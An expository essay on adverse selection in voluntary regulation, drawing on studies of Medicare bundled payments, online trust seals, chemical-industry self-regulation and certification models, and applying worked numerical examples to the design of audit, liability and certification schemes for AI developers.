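Medicare normally pays separately for the hospital stay, the surgeon, any time in a nursing facility and equipment such as a hired wheelchair, so the hospital gains nothing if the total is low. Under the new scheme, Medicare set one price for each patient's care, from the hospital stay until 90 days after discharge. Providers still billed as before, and at the end of the year Medicare compared the bills with the price. If the price was $25,000, the hospital received $2,000 for a patient whose bills came to $23,000 and owed $2,000 for one whose bills came to $27,000. Medicare capped these gains and losses, and hospitals owed nothing in the first year.

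*Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 67 metropolitan areas under the scheme with 104 that kept the old system, using a main sample of 1,416 hospitals. While the scheme was compulsory, it reduced bills by about $790 per patient, or 3 percent, mainly because hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing facilities. The researchers found no clear sign that care got worse or that hospitals avoided expensive patients. But Medicare itself saved nothing, because the prices it paid were close to what the bills would have been under the old system.

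In September 2016, Tom Price, then a member of Congress, led a letter from 179 members calling compulsory participation unethical and unauthorised. He later became health secretary, and in December 2017 Medicare made the scheme voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas, choosing those with the lowest past spending. Of the 279 hospitals there, 73 (about a quarter) decided to stay, and they treated around 37 percent of the patients.

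### Selection on levels and on slopes

Einav and colleagues distinguish two kinds of selection. Under selection on levels, participants join because the formula pays them more for unchanged behaviour, so the government spends money without changing anything. Under selection on slopes, participants join because they can change their behaviour the most, which is what a government that wants change hopes for.

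The compulsory years allowed the researchers to measure both.

| | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left |
|---|---|---|
| Average bills per patient before the scheme | $26,146 | $27,776 |
| Cut in bills while the scheme was compulsory | $791 | $665 |
| Cut in nursing-facility bills | $518 | $176 |
| Share run for profit | 27% | 13% |
| Share that were teaching hospitals | 4% | 16% |

Before the scheme began, the stayers' bills had been about $1,600 lower per patient than the leavers', a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The stayers had also cut their bills by $126 more, but chance could easily explain that difference. The evidence for selection on slopes is stronger for nursing-facility bills, which accounted for most of the savings.

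To compare the two kinds of selection, Einav and colleagues built a model of the decision. A hospital receives a price b for each patient, and its bills under the old system would have been λ (its level). If it changes nothing, it gains b − λ. It can also cut its bills by an amount e, but the effort costs it e²/(2ω), where ω (its slope) is higher for hospitals that find savings easily. The hospital keeps cutting until saving another dollar would cost a dollar of effort, which happens at e = ω. It has then saved ω and spent ω/2 on effort, so its net gain from changing is ω/2. It joins if

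(b − λ) + ω/2 > 0.

Among the hospitals that could choose, ω/2 averaged only $123 per patient, while the difference between price and level had a standard deviation of $2,640. Whether a hospital gained from joining therefore depended mostly on how its existing costs compared with the price.

### Two hospitals and one price

Suppose two hospitals each treat one patient. The thrifty one bills $20,000 and can't bill less. The wasteful one bills $30,000 and could cut that by $4,000 with effort that costs it $2,000. Medicare offers both a price of $25,000.

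The thrifty hospital joins and makes $5,000 without changing anything. The wasteful one would receive $25,000, pay bills of $26,000 and spend $2,000 on effort. It would lose $3,000, so it stays out. Medicare now pays $55,000 for the two patients instead of $50,000, and neither hospital has become more efficient.

The welfare column below uses the researchers' definition, hospital profits minus government spending, with each dollar of spending counted as $1.15. The extra 15 cents represents the harm that taxes do to the economy. The researchers leave patients out of the calculation because they assume the payment system doesn't affect them.

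| Medicare's offer | Who joins | Medicare pays | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | – | $50,000 | 0 |
| $25,000, compulsory | Both | $50,000 | +$2,000 |
| $25,000, voluntary | Thrifty only | $55,000 | −$750 |
| $28,000, voluntary | Both | $56,000 | +$1,100 |
| $20,000 for the thrifty hospital, $28,000 for the wasteful one, voluntary | Both | $48,000 | +$2,300 |

A price of $28,000 is just enough to attract the wasteful hospital, but Medicare then also overpays the thrifty one by $8,000. Setting a separate price for each hospital avoids this and is better than making the scheme mandatory, because Medicare keeps some of the savings. But Medicare would have to know each hospital's level and slope to set those prices.

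The example also shows why a hospital's interest in joining can differ from the public's. A price that is high relative to the hospital's level gives it a reason to join but makes its participation more expensive for taxpayers. Joining raises welfare only if ω/2 is greater than 15 percent of b − λ.

### Was the voluntary version worse?

Einav and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened if Medicare had kept the scheme compulsory, or abolished it, for the hospitals that were given a choice. They estimated that the compulsory version would have raised welfare by $402 per patient compared with the old system, while the voluntary version raised it by only $127.

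Most of the $275 difference comes from low participation. In the model, the hospitals that stayed had 38.8 percent of patients. A random sample of hospitals with that share would have produced 38.8 percent of the $402, or about $156. The remaining $29 of the difference is due to which hospitals stayed.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of each kind of selection. Prices in the voluntary period were on average $1,859 lower than the bills would have been under the old system. If a random 38.8 percent had opted in, Medicare would have saved about $721 per patient, averaged over all patients. The actual saving was $463, so selection on levels cost Medicare about $258 per patient. At a welfare loss of 15 cents per dollar, that reduced welfare by $39, while selection on slopes increased it by about $10.

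These results differ from those in the study's earlier working paper, also called *Voluntary Regulation*. There, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) estimated that the voluntary scheme reduced welfare by $179 per patient compared with the old system. They assumed that a fall in bills of about 7 percent between the first two periods would continue into the voluntary one. The published version uses data from that period, in which bills rose slightly. This probably explains much of the change, because higher bills under the old system make a fixed price look like a better deal for taxpayers. In both versions, estimated welfare is higher under the compulsory scheme than under the voluntary one, by $393 in the working paper and $275 in the published version.

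That ranking depends on how to interpret hospitals' reluctance to join. The model includes a term for everything else that affects the decision, such as administrative costs or a preference for the familiar. This term averages about −$7,700 per patient in the published version, though the estimate is very imprecise, and the welfare figures above exclude it. If it represents real costs, forcing hospitals to take part is very wasteful and the voluntary version is much better. But $7,700 is nearly a third of the cost of the whole treatment, which seems too much for hospitals that had already run the scheme for two years, so inertia is a more plausible explanation for most of it.

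Medicare has since gone back to requiring hospitals to take part. In January 2026 it began a five-year scheme that covers five kinds of surgery at about 741 hospitals, according to Health Capital Consultants' *Study Questions Sustainability of Voluntary Bundled Payments*. The American Hospital Association wants participation to be voluntary because many of the selected hospitals are too small or too poor to make the necessary investments.

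### Better payment targets

Medicare could reduce selection on levels by matching each hospital's price more closely to what it would otherwise have billed. Einav and colleagues estimated the effect while keeping average prices about the same. Compared with the old system, a uniform price would raise welfare by $91 per patient. The actual prices, which took some account of past bills, raised it by $133, and the best prices Medicare could feasibly set would raise it by $150. The $133 differs slightly from the $127 above because this calculation only approximates the actual prices.

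Medicare could also leave the hospital stay out of the price. It already paid a fixed amount for the stay under the old system, so the scheme gave hospitals no new reason to economise on it. But the cost of the stay varies between hospitals, so including it gives some of them an unearned gain from joining. With the stay excluded, even a uniform price would raise welfare by $130. This approach would help a regulator that can't measure participants well, because it only needs to know which costs the scheme can't change.

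Medicare's own plan went in the opposite direction. In the first two years, the price was based two-thirds on the hospital's own past bills and one-third on the regional average. By the last two years, it was to be based entirely on the regional average, which rewards hospitals that are already cheaper than their neighbours.

Basing prices on a hospital's own record has drawbacks too. Medicare would then pay less to hospitals that are already efficient, which seems unfair. Hospitals may also have less reason to improve, because cutting their bills this year could lower their price next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. Medicare also lacks the information to set prices precisely. The hospital characteristics available to the researchers, such as size and ownership, explained less than a third of the variation in levels.

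### Hospitals that joined for the money

An earlier Medicare scheme is a useful comparison because its prices left hospitals little to gain from joining and changing nothing. Hospitals could volunteer for Bundled Payments for Care Improvement from late 2013, and by the end of 2016 about 300 of roughly 2,530 had joined for hip and knee replacements. Medicare based each hospital's target price on that hospital's spending from 2009 to 2012, adjusted it for the national trend and subtracted 2 percent. A hospital that changed nothing and whose spending followed the trend would therefore lose a little money.

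*Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs* (Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, 2023) studies which hospitals joined and how much they saved. Those that joined were larger, were more often teaching hospitals and cost about $2,000 more per patient than the others. A simple comparison of the two groups could not separate the effect of the scheme from these differences.

The researchers therefore looked for hospitals that had more to gain for reasons that predated the scheme. A hospital with many joint-replacement patients could spread the fixed costs of taking part over more of them, and one with high spending after discharge had more to cut. The researchers used 2007 data to predict both measures, then compared how spending changed at hospitals above the median on both with how it changed at other hospitals.

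To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 20 percent of the hospitals with more to gain join, compared with 5 percent of the rest, and average spending falls by 1.65 percentage points more in the first group. If the prospect of a larger gain affects spending only by persuading hospitals to join, the extra 15 percent that join must account for the whole difference, so they cut their spending by an average of 1.65/0.15 = 11 percent.

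The actual estimate was also 11 percent, or about $2,750 per patient. The usual method, which compares the change in spending at hospitals that joined with the change at those that didn't, gave only 3 percent. Gupta and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that, without the scheme, spending would have fallen less at the hospitals that joined than elsewhere.

The method fails if large, expensive hospitals were about to cut their spending anyway. Two checks make this seem less likely. Spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before the scheme began. The 2007 measure also didn't predict joining or savings for six other kinds of treatment the scheme covered, including joint replacement in the arm and shoulder.

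The prospect of financial gain influenced relatively few hospitals' decisions to join. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a larger expected gain would lead fewer than 20 percent of all hospitals to join. In official interviews, more than half of the respondents said they had joined mainly to learn about the new kind of payment. The researchers also found no detectable tendency for hospitals that could save more to join more often (selection on slopes). Hospitals that joined saved about 10 percent, compared with an estimated 13 percent for all hospitals if joining had been mandatory. Many hospitals may not have known how much they could save, because the old system had given them little reason to coordinate care after discharge.

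This may help explain why the results differ from those of Einav and colleagues, who found a little selection on slopes. The hospitals in their study had two years of experience before they chose.

Gupta and colleagues have since revised and renamed their paper, most recently in October 2024 according to Gupta (2025). In the first version, they warned that financial rewards alone would attract few participants. The new version, *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* (Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, 2023), concludes more favourably that such rewards increase both participation and savings. Participating hospitals were disproportionately non-profit overall, but those that joined for the money were disproportionately for-profit. This second group also saved more than the average participant because they cut services more aggressively.

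Both versions report some harm to patients. In the first version, short-term deaths and the other outcomes Medicare monitored did not change, but more patients needed a second operation to correct the original one, an outcome Medicare did not monitor. Participants who respond strongly to a reward may also be the most willing to neglect anything the reward doesn't depend on.

### What carries over to AI developers

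The clearest lesson for AI is that a reward for meeting a fixed standard attracts developers that already meet it. Suppose a government offers tax relief to any developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. A developer that already runs such tests would get the relief without changing anything, while one that would have to build a testing team may decide that the relief isn't worth it. Many developers could therefore join without any of them doing more testing.

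The earlier model of 80 safe and 20 risky developers shows how much this can cost. In that model, joining cost a developer $1 million and a discovered problem cost it $10 million. Suppose that a risky developer can now also spend $1 million to cut its chance of a problem from 40 to 20 percent. A bonus of $5 million for a clean inspection is then just enough to make it join and improve:

0.8 × 5 − 1 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 0.

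A risky developer that joined without improving would lose $2 million. The bonus therefore prevents 4 problems on average among the 20 risky developers, who receive $80 million in total. But the 80 safe developers collect $380 million without changing anything. A flat reward would be even less effective here because it wouldn't depend on improvement at all.

Payments to safe developers are mostly transfers, so at a social cost of 15 cents per dollar paid, the $380 million would cost society about $57 million. Medicare's savings were too small to justify much overpayment, but an AI regulator may reasonably tolerate more if the problems the regulator prevents are serious enough.

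If the regulator could pay only for improvement on a developer's own record, the safe developers would receive nothing and the bill would fall from $460 million to $80 million. But the comparison with hospitals is weak here, because developers would have much less data. Medicare has a bill for every patient, and Einav and colleagues had about 379,000 of these treatments to study from the compulsory period alone. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and their serious incidents are rare. If a developer averages one incident a year, and incidents are independent, it will have none in about 37 percent of years, so a year without incidents is weak evidence of its risk. A regulator that used such a year as a baseline would reward or punish developers largely for luck. A developer that knew about the baseline in advance might also delay safety work until after the regulator had measured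 it.

The regulator could instead pay for a specific change, such as a new outside audit or stronger protection of model weights. It can check whether a developer already had such a measure more easily than it can estimate the developer's risk. But a developer might adopt the measure without becoming any safer.

A regulator also can't randomly assign developers to schemes to learn which ones would respond most, because there are too few developers for a reliable comparison. Connecticut will face a version of this problem when it evaluates its certification pilot. Gupta and colleagues studied about 2,500 hospitals, and the usual comparison still gave an estimate only about a quarter as large as theirs.

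But a government could follow the same order as Medicare, requiring every frontier developer to undergo the same audits for two years and then making them voluntary. It would then know what the audits had found at the companies that left, and whether those that stayed had improved during the two years or had been in good shape from the start.

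## Trust seals and industry programmes that attracted weaker firms

Many voluntary schemes offer participants a better reputation but no money. Customers trust a website more when it displays a seal, or a manufacturer more when it says it follows its industry's code. In the model, a flat reward attracts safe firms first because risky ones fear what inspectors will find. But two well-known schemes that did little inspecting attracted firms that were worse than average.

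### Online trust seals

In the 2000s, American websites could buy privacy seals from TRUSTe or from BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with these seals deserved more trust than others. Edelman used a large internet provider's data to identify about half a million of the most visited sites, then checked them against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on.

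SiteAdvisor's software visited the sites automatically. It entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers to look for spyware, and searched for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
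| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should reassure customers only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites, 0.38 percent of which had it, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 members were untrustworthy. About seven would have been if members were no better than other sites, but the difference could be due to chance.

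TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments when admitting members, and at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. This process was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

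TRUSTe's members also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures include members outside the list of most visited sites. Edelman judged past members by their later conduct, so the early figures are less reliable. But the trend fits his explanation of how a misleading seal can survive. Respectable companies gave the seal a good name, and customers were slow to notice when less respectable ones began to use it.

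In response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. It also said that some of the four bad members Edelman had named had left the programme, and that it had listed another by mistake. Removing all four would lower the share of members rated untrustworthy only from 5.4 to 5.0 percent. The complaint about SiteAdvisor is more serious, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what customers probably cared about, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

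The gap may also exist because TRUSTe's members ran bigger and more complicated sites, which could fail the tests in more ways. It remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for traffic and then compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. But the study doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because a site with fifty forms has more chances to fail than a site with one. Closer scrutiny of members can't explain the gap, since the same software tested every site.

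### How a harder test changes who applies

If nobody inspects, firms need not fear that problems will be found, so a flat reward must be worth the same minimum amount to safe and risky firms before they join. Who joins then depends on who values the reward more, and a seal is worth most to a firm that customers would otherwise distrust.

Suppose a well-known website is careful with its customers' data and an obscure one is careless. A seal that is easy to get costs each of them $2,000 a year. Before the fee, the seal adds $5,000 to the obscure site's profits but only $1,000 to the well-known site's, because most of the well-known site's customers already trust it.

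The certifier then starts inspecting applicants and raises its fee to $3,000. The careful site already meets the new standard, but the careless one would have to spend $6,000 a year to meet it. Customers learn that the seal is now reliable, so it becomes worth $3,000 more to each site.

| | Careful site | Careless site |
|---|---|---|
| Easy seal: value − fee | 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 | 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 |
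| Hard seal: value − fee − cost of complying | 4,000 − 3,000 − 0 = 1,000 | 8,000 − 3,000 − 6,000 = −1,000 |

Only the careless site applies for the easy seal, and only the careful one applies for the hard seal.

Raising the standard works only if customers notice. If the seal were still worth $1,000 to one site and $5,000 to the other, neither would apply, and the certifier would lose all its business by becoming stricter. BBBOnLine's small membership may partly reflect this problem. But if the stricter seal were worth more than $9,000 to the careless site, that site would improve its practices and join, which would also be a good outcome as long as the certifier kept checking.

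A certifier may also have little reason to become stricter. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers paid for each certificate earn nothing by rejecting an applicant. AI certifiers would have the same conflict of interest if developers paid them.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association started Responsible Care in 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly during the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

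King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, 130 of which were in the programme in 1990. They used the toxic emissions reports that large plants must file by law, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the estimated norm for a plant with the same number of employees in the same branch of the industry.

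Members tended to be larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than other firms, and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. They also emitted more than expected for their size and branch. Only these higher emissions are evidence of adverse selection, because the other differences could simply mean that prominent chemical companies had the most to gain from a better public image.

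Joining Responsible Care did not seem to make members cleaner. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. But members improved no faster than before, so the faster improvement came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to those firms.

In one analysis, members also improved more slowly than comparable non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that comparison had little power to detect an effect. The safest conclusion is that the study found no benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

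### Were members really dirtier?

King and Lenox compared plants with others of similar size, so size alone can't explain why Responsible Care's members looked dirtier. They also accounted for how well known a firm was, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

But firms reported their own emissions. A company under close scrutiny may measure its pollution more carefully, and would then look dirtier than a careless competitor that underestimated its own. Measuring size by number of employees could also mislead. A plant that makes the same amount with half the workers would appear too dirty for its size even if it polluted no more than others. King and Lenox acknowledge both possibilities. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes these errors if they stay constant, but this only helps show whether members improved, not which firms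 joined.

Later research supports the finding that members polluted more. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from firms' reasons for joining. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that it found higher emissions at members' plants in the early years, and that their own results agree. Both studies concern the same programme, so they don't show that industry codes in general attract dirty firms.

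Responsible Care also covered more than emissions. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews at 16 medium-sized members, all of which had begun to demand more from the companies that distributed their chemicals. A study of factory emissions would not detect that change.

The industry replied that the programme had changed. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. In 2005 the association introduced outside certification for Responsible Care itself. Vidovic and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that members' emissions then fell relative to those of other plants but remained higher, and that their rate of decline did not change by a statistically significant amount. Certification seems to have helped somewhat without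 making members unusually clean.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It says that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 percent since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent. Without figures for similar firms outside the programme, we can't tell how much of either change is due to membership.

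### What difference expulsion makes

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade-association programmes, based on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

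Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to establish it. The programmes covered different industries and had different rules, so something other than expulsion could account for the pattern. Still, the comparison helps answer the objection that members look dirtier only because they report more carefully. If that were generally true, members should have looked dirtier in every programme, including the one that cleaner firms joined.

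Nash describes expulsions from the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to customers. The association started its own code in 1991 and expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it voted in 1998 to require outside audits on site, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Auditors had completed more than 120 visits by April 2000, and only three companies needed a second one.

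The association expelled these companies for refusing inspection, which is easier to prove than poor environmental performance. Nobody knows whether the expelled companies were dirtier than the rest, because the association doesn't publish their names. The audits checked whether a company had the required procedures, not how well they worked.

The distributors could be strict because their suppliers wanted them to be. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the companies that handled their products, so a distributor outside the code risked losing business. Strict rules are riskier for an ordinary trade association, which depends on membership fees, because a company that dislikes the rules can leave and still benefit from the association's lobbying.

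Tolerating weak members can also discourage better companies from joining. Lenox suggests that some small, clean companies may have stayed out of Responsible Care because joining would have damaged their reputations. If so, the programme had the same problem as the used-car market, where bad cars drive out good ones. An AI pledge that every developer can sign could put off careful developers for the same reason.

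### Mexico's Clean Industry certificate

A government can offer certified firms benefits more valuable than a good reputation. Under Mexico's Clean Industry programme, for example, a firm certified as clean can in effect delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

Avoiding inspection, like liability protection, is worth most to the riskiest firms. Suppose an inspection has a 5 percent chance of leading to a fine of 10 at a clean plant and a 40 percent chance at a dirty one. Avoiding the inspection is then worth 0.5 to the clean plant and 4 to the dirty one. If applying for the certificate costs 1, the clean plant stays out, and the dirty plant applies if it can clean up for less than 3. The certificate would then attract dirty plants and improve them, which is better for the environment than rewarding plants that were already clean.

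If cleaning up costs the dirty plant more than 3, neither plant applies. To attract the clean one, the government would have to make applying cheaper or hope that customers value the certificate. Lowering the cost of applying to 0.4 would bring in the clean plant, and the dirty one would still stay out if cleaning up cost it more than 3.6. Selection would then be favourable, and inspectors could focus on plants without a certificate.

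After certification, a plant that cleaned up to qualify looks the same as one that was always clean. To tell which kind the programme attracted, a researcher needs records from before each plant applied. Delaying inspections also lets a certified plant return to its old practices unnoticed.

American regulators can rarely offer so much. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA offers little because it takes a political risk when it rewards businesses it is supposed to police. They predict that few firms will join any but its most inconsequential voluntary programmes.

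### Why firms pay for noisy certificates

A certificate can also be popular with firms because it reveals little about them. Suppose a certifier sells ratings unrelated to quality to the four firms in the earlier example, whose products have quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. If all four buy one, customers value every product at the average, 2.5. If customers also assume that any firm without a rating has quality 1, every firm will pay up to 1.5 for a rating. The worst firm would pay nothing for an accurate rating, since customers would value its product at 1 either way.

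Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu's *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) presents a model in which a firm knows its own value but investors receive its disclosure with random errors. The errors help a weak firm because investors may mistake it for a better one. As a result, all firms may disclose even if disclosure costs money, which can't happen in the standard model without errors.

In a model by Bertomeu and colleagues, raising the fee for a rating can increase participation. A firm will pay a higher fee only if staying silent makes it look worse, and silence looks worst when only the weakest firms are silent. This is one of two possible outcomes when some firms stay silent; in the other, a higher fee reduces participation as usual. The researchers use the model to explain why many large companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics consider expensive and unreliable.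 They also find that rules to improve the quality of ratings may reduce the number of firms that buy them. A government that judged its scheme by the number of certified AI developers could therefore mistake a decline in the certificate's quality for success.

Sellers may also prefer noisy certificates because they can weaken price competition. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, consider two competing sellers. If their products are equally good and accurate certificates reveal this, customers choose on price alone, and competition eliminates the sellers' profits. If the certificates contain errors, one product may look better than the other, and its seller can charge more.

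Errors also lower profits by hiding differences in quality. In theory this second effect is larger unless buyers especially dislike getting less than they expected. In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory experiments, sellers generally earned more with noisy certificates than with accurate ones, and the advantage was larger when the products were similar in quality. If leading AI developers have similarly safe systems, they may have little commercial reason to demand a more accurate test.

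### Certificates that buyers can't interpret

Even a perfectly accurate certificate may fail to attract good firms. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI providers, each of which can offer an ordinary model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A provider that offers the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it, and the rest judge by price and speed.

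Suppose the extra reliability is worth 6 to each user, the delay reduces that value by 1, and running the model costs the provider an extra 1 per user. The reliable model would then create a net benefit of 4 per user, before the costs of development and certification. But if only a quarter of users understand the certificate, the average user sees a benefit of 1.5, less than the combined 2 for the delay and extra running cost. Either provider would earn less by offering the reliable model, so neither offers it. At least a third of users would have to understand the certificate for the reliable model to be as profitable, and more than that once the provider has to recover its fixed costs.

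In what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, no provider finds it worthwhile to earn a certificate. This differs from what happened with TRUSTe, because unreliable providers can't get the certificate at all. The model leaves out reputation built up over time and large business customers with their own experts.

The remedies also differ. Standardised tests that more people understand would increase the reward for reliability. A minimum standard would remove unreliable models from the market, including those good enough for low-stakes uses. Liability makes unreliable models more expensive for their providers, so it can improve quality even if most users never learn to read a certificate.

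## A choice between audit and strict liability

A regulator can set terms for developers that join a scheme and for those that stay out, then let each developer choose. Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist, proposes this for AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article. He argues that regulators often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that developers, knowing this, behave strategically. Rules that ignore this problem can backfire. Fryer works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms had produced more meritocratic results than human judgement alone.

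The proposal lets developers choose between two tracks. On the audit track, a developer gives a certified auditor full access and faces lighter rules in return. On the liability track, it can keep its secrets but must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful (strict liability). A developer that knows its systems are safe has little to fear from an auditor, while one with a lot to hide would rather pay for the harm. The regulator therefore learns from each developer's choice which kind it is.

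Parts of this idea are older. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes earlier proposals that would protect certified companies from most lawsuits, impose strict liability for harm from uncertified AI, and make insurance mandatory.

### How large the audit penalty must be

In the base model, the safe developer has a 5 percent chance of a problem and the risky developer has a 40 percent chance. Suppose the audit track costs a developer $1 million, plus a penalty F if the auditor finds a problem. The liability track costs $2 million, because the ordinary rules involve more work, plus $10 million for each problem. The table shows each developer's expected cost in millions of dollars.

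| | Audit track, F = 10 | Audit track, F = 20 | Liability track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Risky developer | 5 | 9 | 6 |

With a penalty of 20, the safe developer chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability. With a penalty of 10, both choose the audit, so their choices don't distinguish the safe developer from the risky one.

A developer with a chance p of a problem prefers the audit if 1 + pF is less than 2 + 10p, so F must be below 10 + 1/p. That limit is 30 for the safe developer and 12.5 for the risky one. The menu separates them only if F is between 12.5 and 30. Above 30, both choose liability. Problems cost developers money on both tracks, so this menu avoids the main defect of paying developers for each problem they report.

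In the earlier group of 100 developers, a penalty of 20 keeps the risky ones away from auditors, so auditors never see 8 of the 12 expected problems. With a penalty of 10, auditors see every developer. A regulator looking for dangers should therefore prefer the lower penalty, even though it doesn't separate the risky developers from the rest.

### When auditors make mistakes

If auditors miss half of all problems, the risky developer faces the penalty only 20 percent of the time. At F = 20, the audit track costs it 5 instead of 9, so it chooses that track, as the safe developer does. To separate them again, the regulator has to raise the penalty to between 25 and 60.

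A regulator that doesn't know whether its auditors catch all problems or only half can set the penalty F between 25 and 30, which works in both cases. If auditors might catch as few as 40 percent, no single penalty works in every case, because F would have to be at least 31.25 for auditors who catch 40 percent and at most 30 for auditors who catch everything.

False alarms do more damage. Suppose auditors catch every real problem but report a problem at 5 percent of developers that have none. The safe developer's chance of a penalty nearly doubles to 9.75 percent, while the risky one's rises only from 40 to 43 percent. The range of penalties that works shrinks to about 11.6 to 15.4. At F = 20, the safe developer now expects to pay 2.95 on the audit track, so it chooses liability and the auditors have no clients.

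### The terms for developers that stay out

In this example, the safe developer accepts an audit without a reward because strict liability would cost it 2.5. In the base model, staying out cost nothing, so the developer would have required a reward to accept one.

Changing the terms of the liability track can reverse which developers choose the audit. If the fixed cost of the liability track falls from 2 to 0.5 and the audit penalty is 5, the safe developer pays 1.25 under the audit and 1 under liability, so it chooses liability. The risky developer pays 3 under the audit and 4.5 under liability, so it chooses the audit. Only risky developers now choose the audit, even though its cost and accuracy have not changed.

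A harsher liability track gives the regulator more room for error in setting the penalty. With a fixed cost of 3 instead of 2, any penalty between 15 and 50 separates the two types. But developers can also withdraw their products, as the companies in Fryer's hiring example did. At that fixed cost, the risky developer expects to pay 7 on the liability track, so it will drop a product that earns less than 7. The public gains if the product does more harm than good, but loses if the extra cost is only paperwork.

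The regulator also has to keep its promise of secrecy. It may be tempted to inspect every developer on the liability track, since choosing that track is evidence of risk. At F = 20, the risky developer saves 3 by choosing liability. If it expects inspections to cost more than 3, it will choose the audit instead, and its choice will no longer reveal that it is risky.

### Charging outsiders the average harm

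In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023) propose a tax scheme for pollution where the government knows total emissions but not how much each firm emits. A firm can certify its own emissions and pay tax on them. Each firm that doesn't is taxed on the average emissions of all uncertified firms, so its tax depends on which other firms have certified.

In an AI example, five developers of equal size cause harm of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each can prove how much harm it causes at a cost of 1.5.

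1. At first no developer is certified, so each one pays the average, 6. The developer with harm of 2 would pay 3.5 if it certified, and the one with harm of 4 would pay 5.5, so both certify. The developer with harm of 6 would pay 7.5, so it waits.
2. The remaining three cause average harm of 8, so the charge rises to 8. The developer with harm of 6 now saves 0.5 by certifying.

The charge for the last two developers then rises to 9. The one with harm of 8 would pay 9.5 if it certified, so it doesn't, and the process stops. If certification cost less than 1, that developer would certify too, and the government could work out the harm from the last developer by subtraction.

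This is the unravelling of silence described earlier, except that the government calculates what silent developers owe and charges them. Ordinary unravelling depends on customers to treat silence as bad news, and experiments suggest that many don't. The government doesn't need to know how harm is distributed among developers, because after each round it can subtract the harm that certified developers have proved from the total. Cicala and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps produces the same outcome as if the government had known the distribution from the start.

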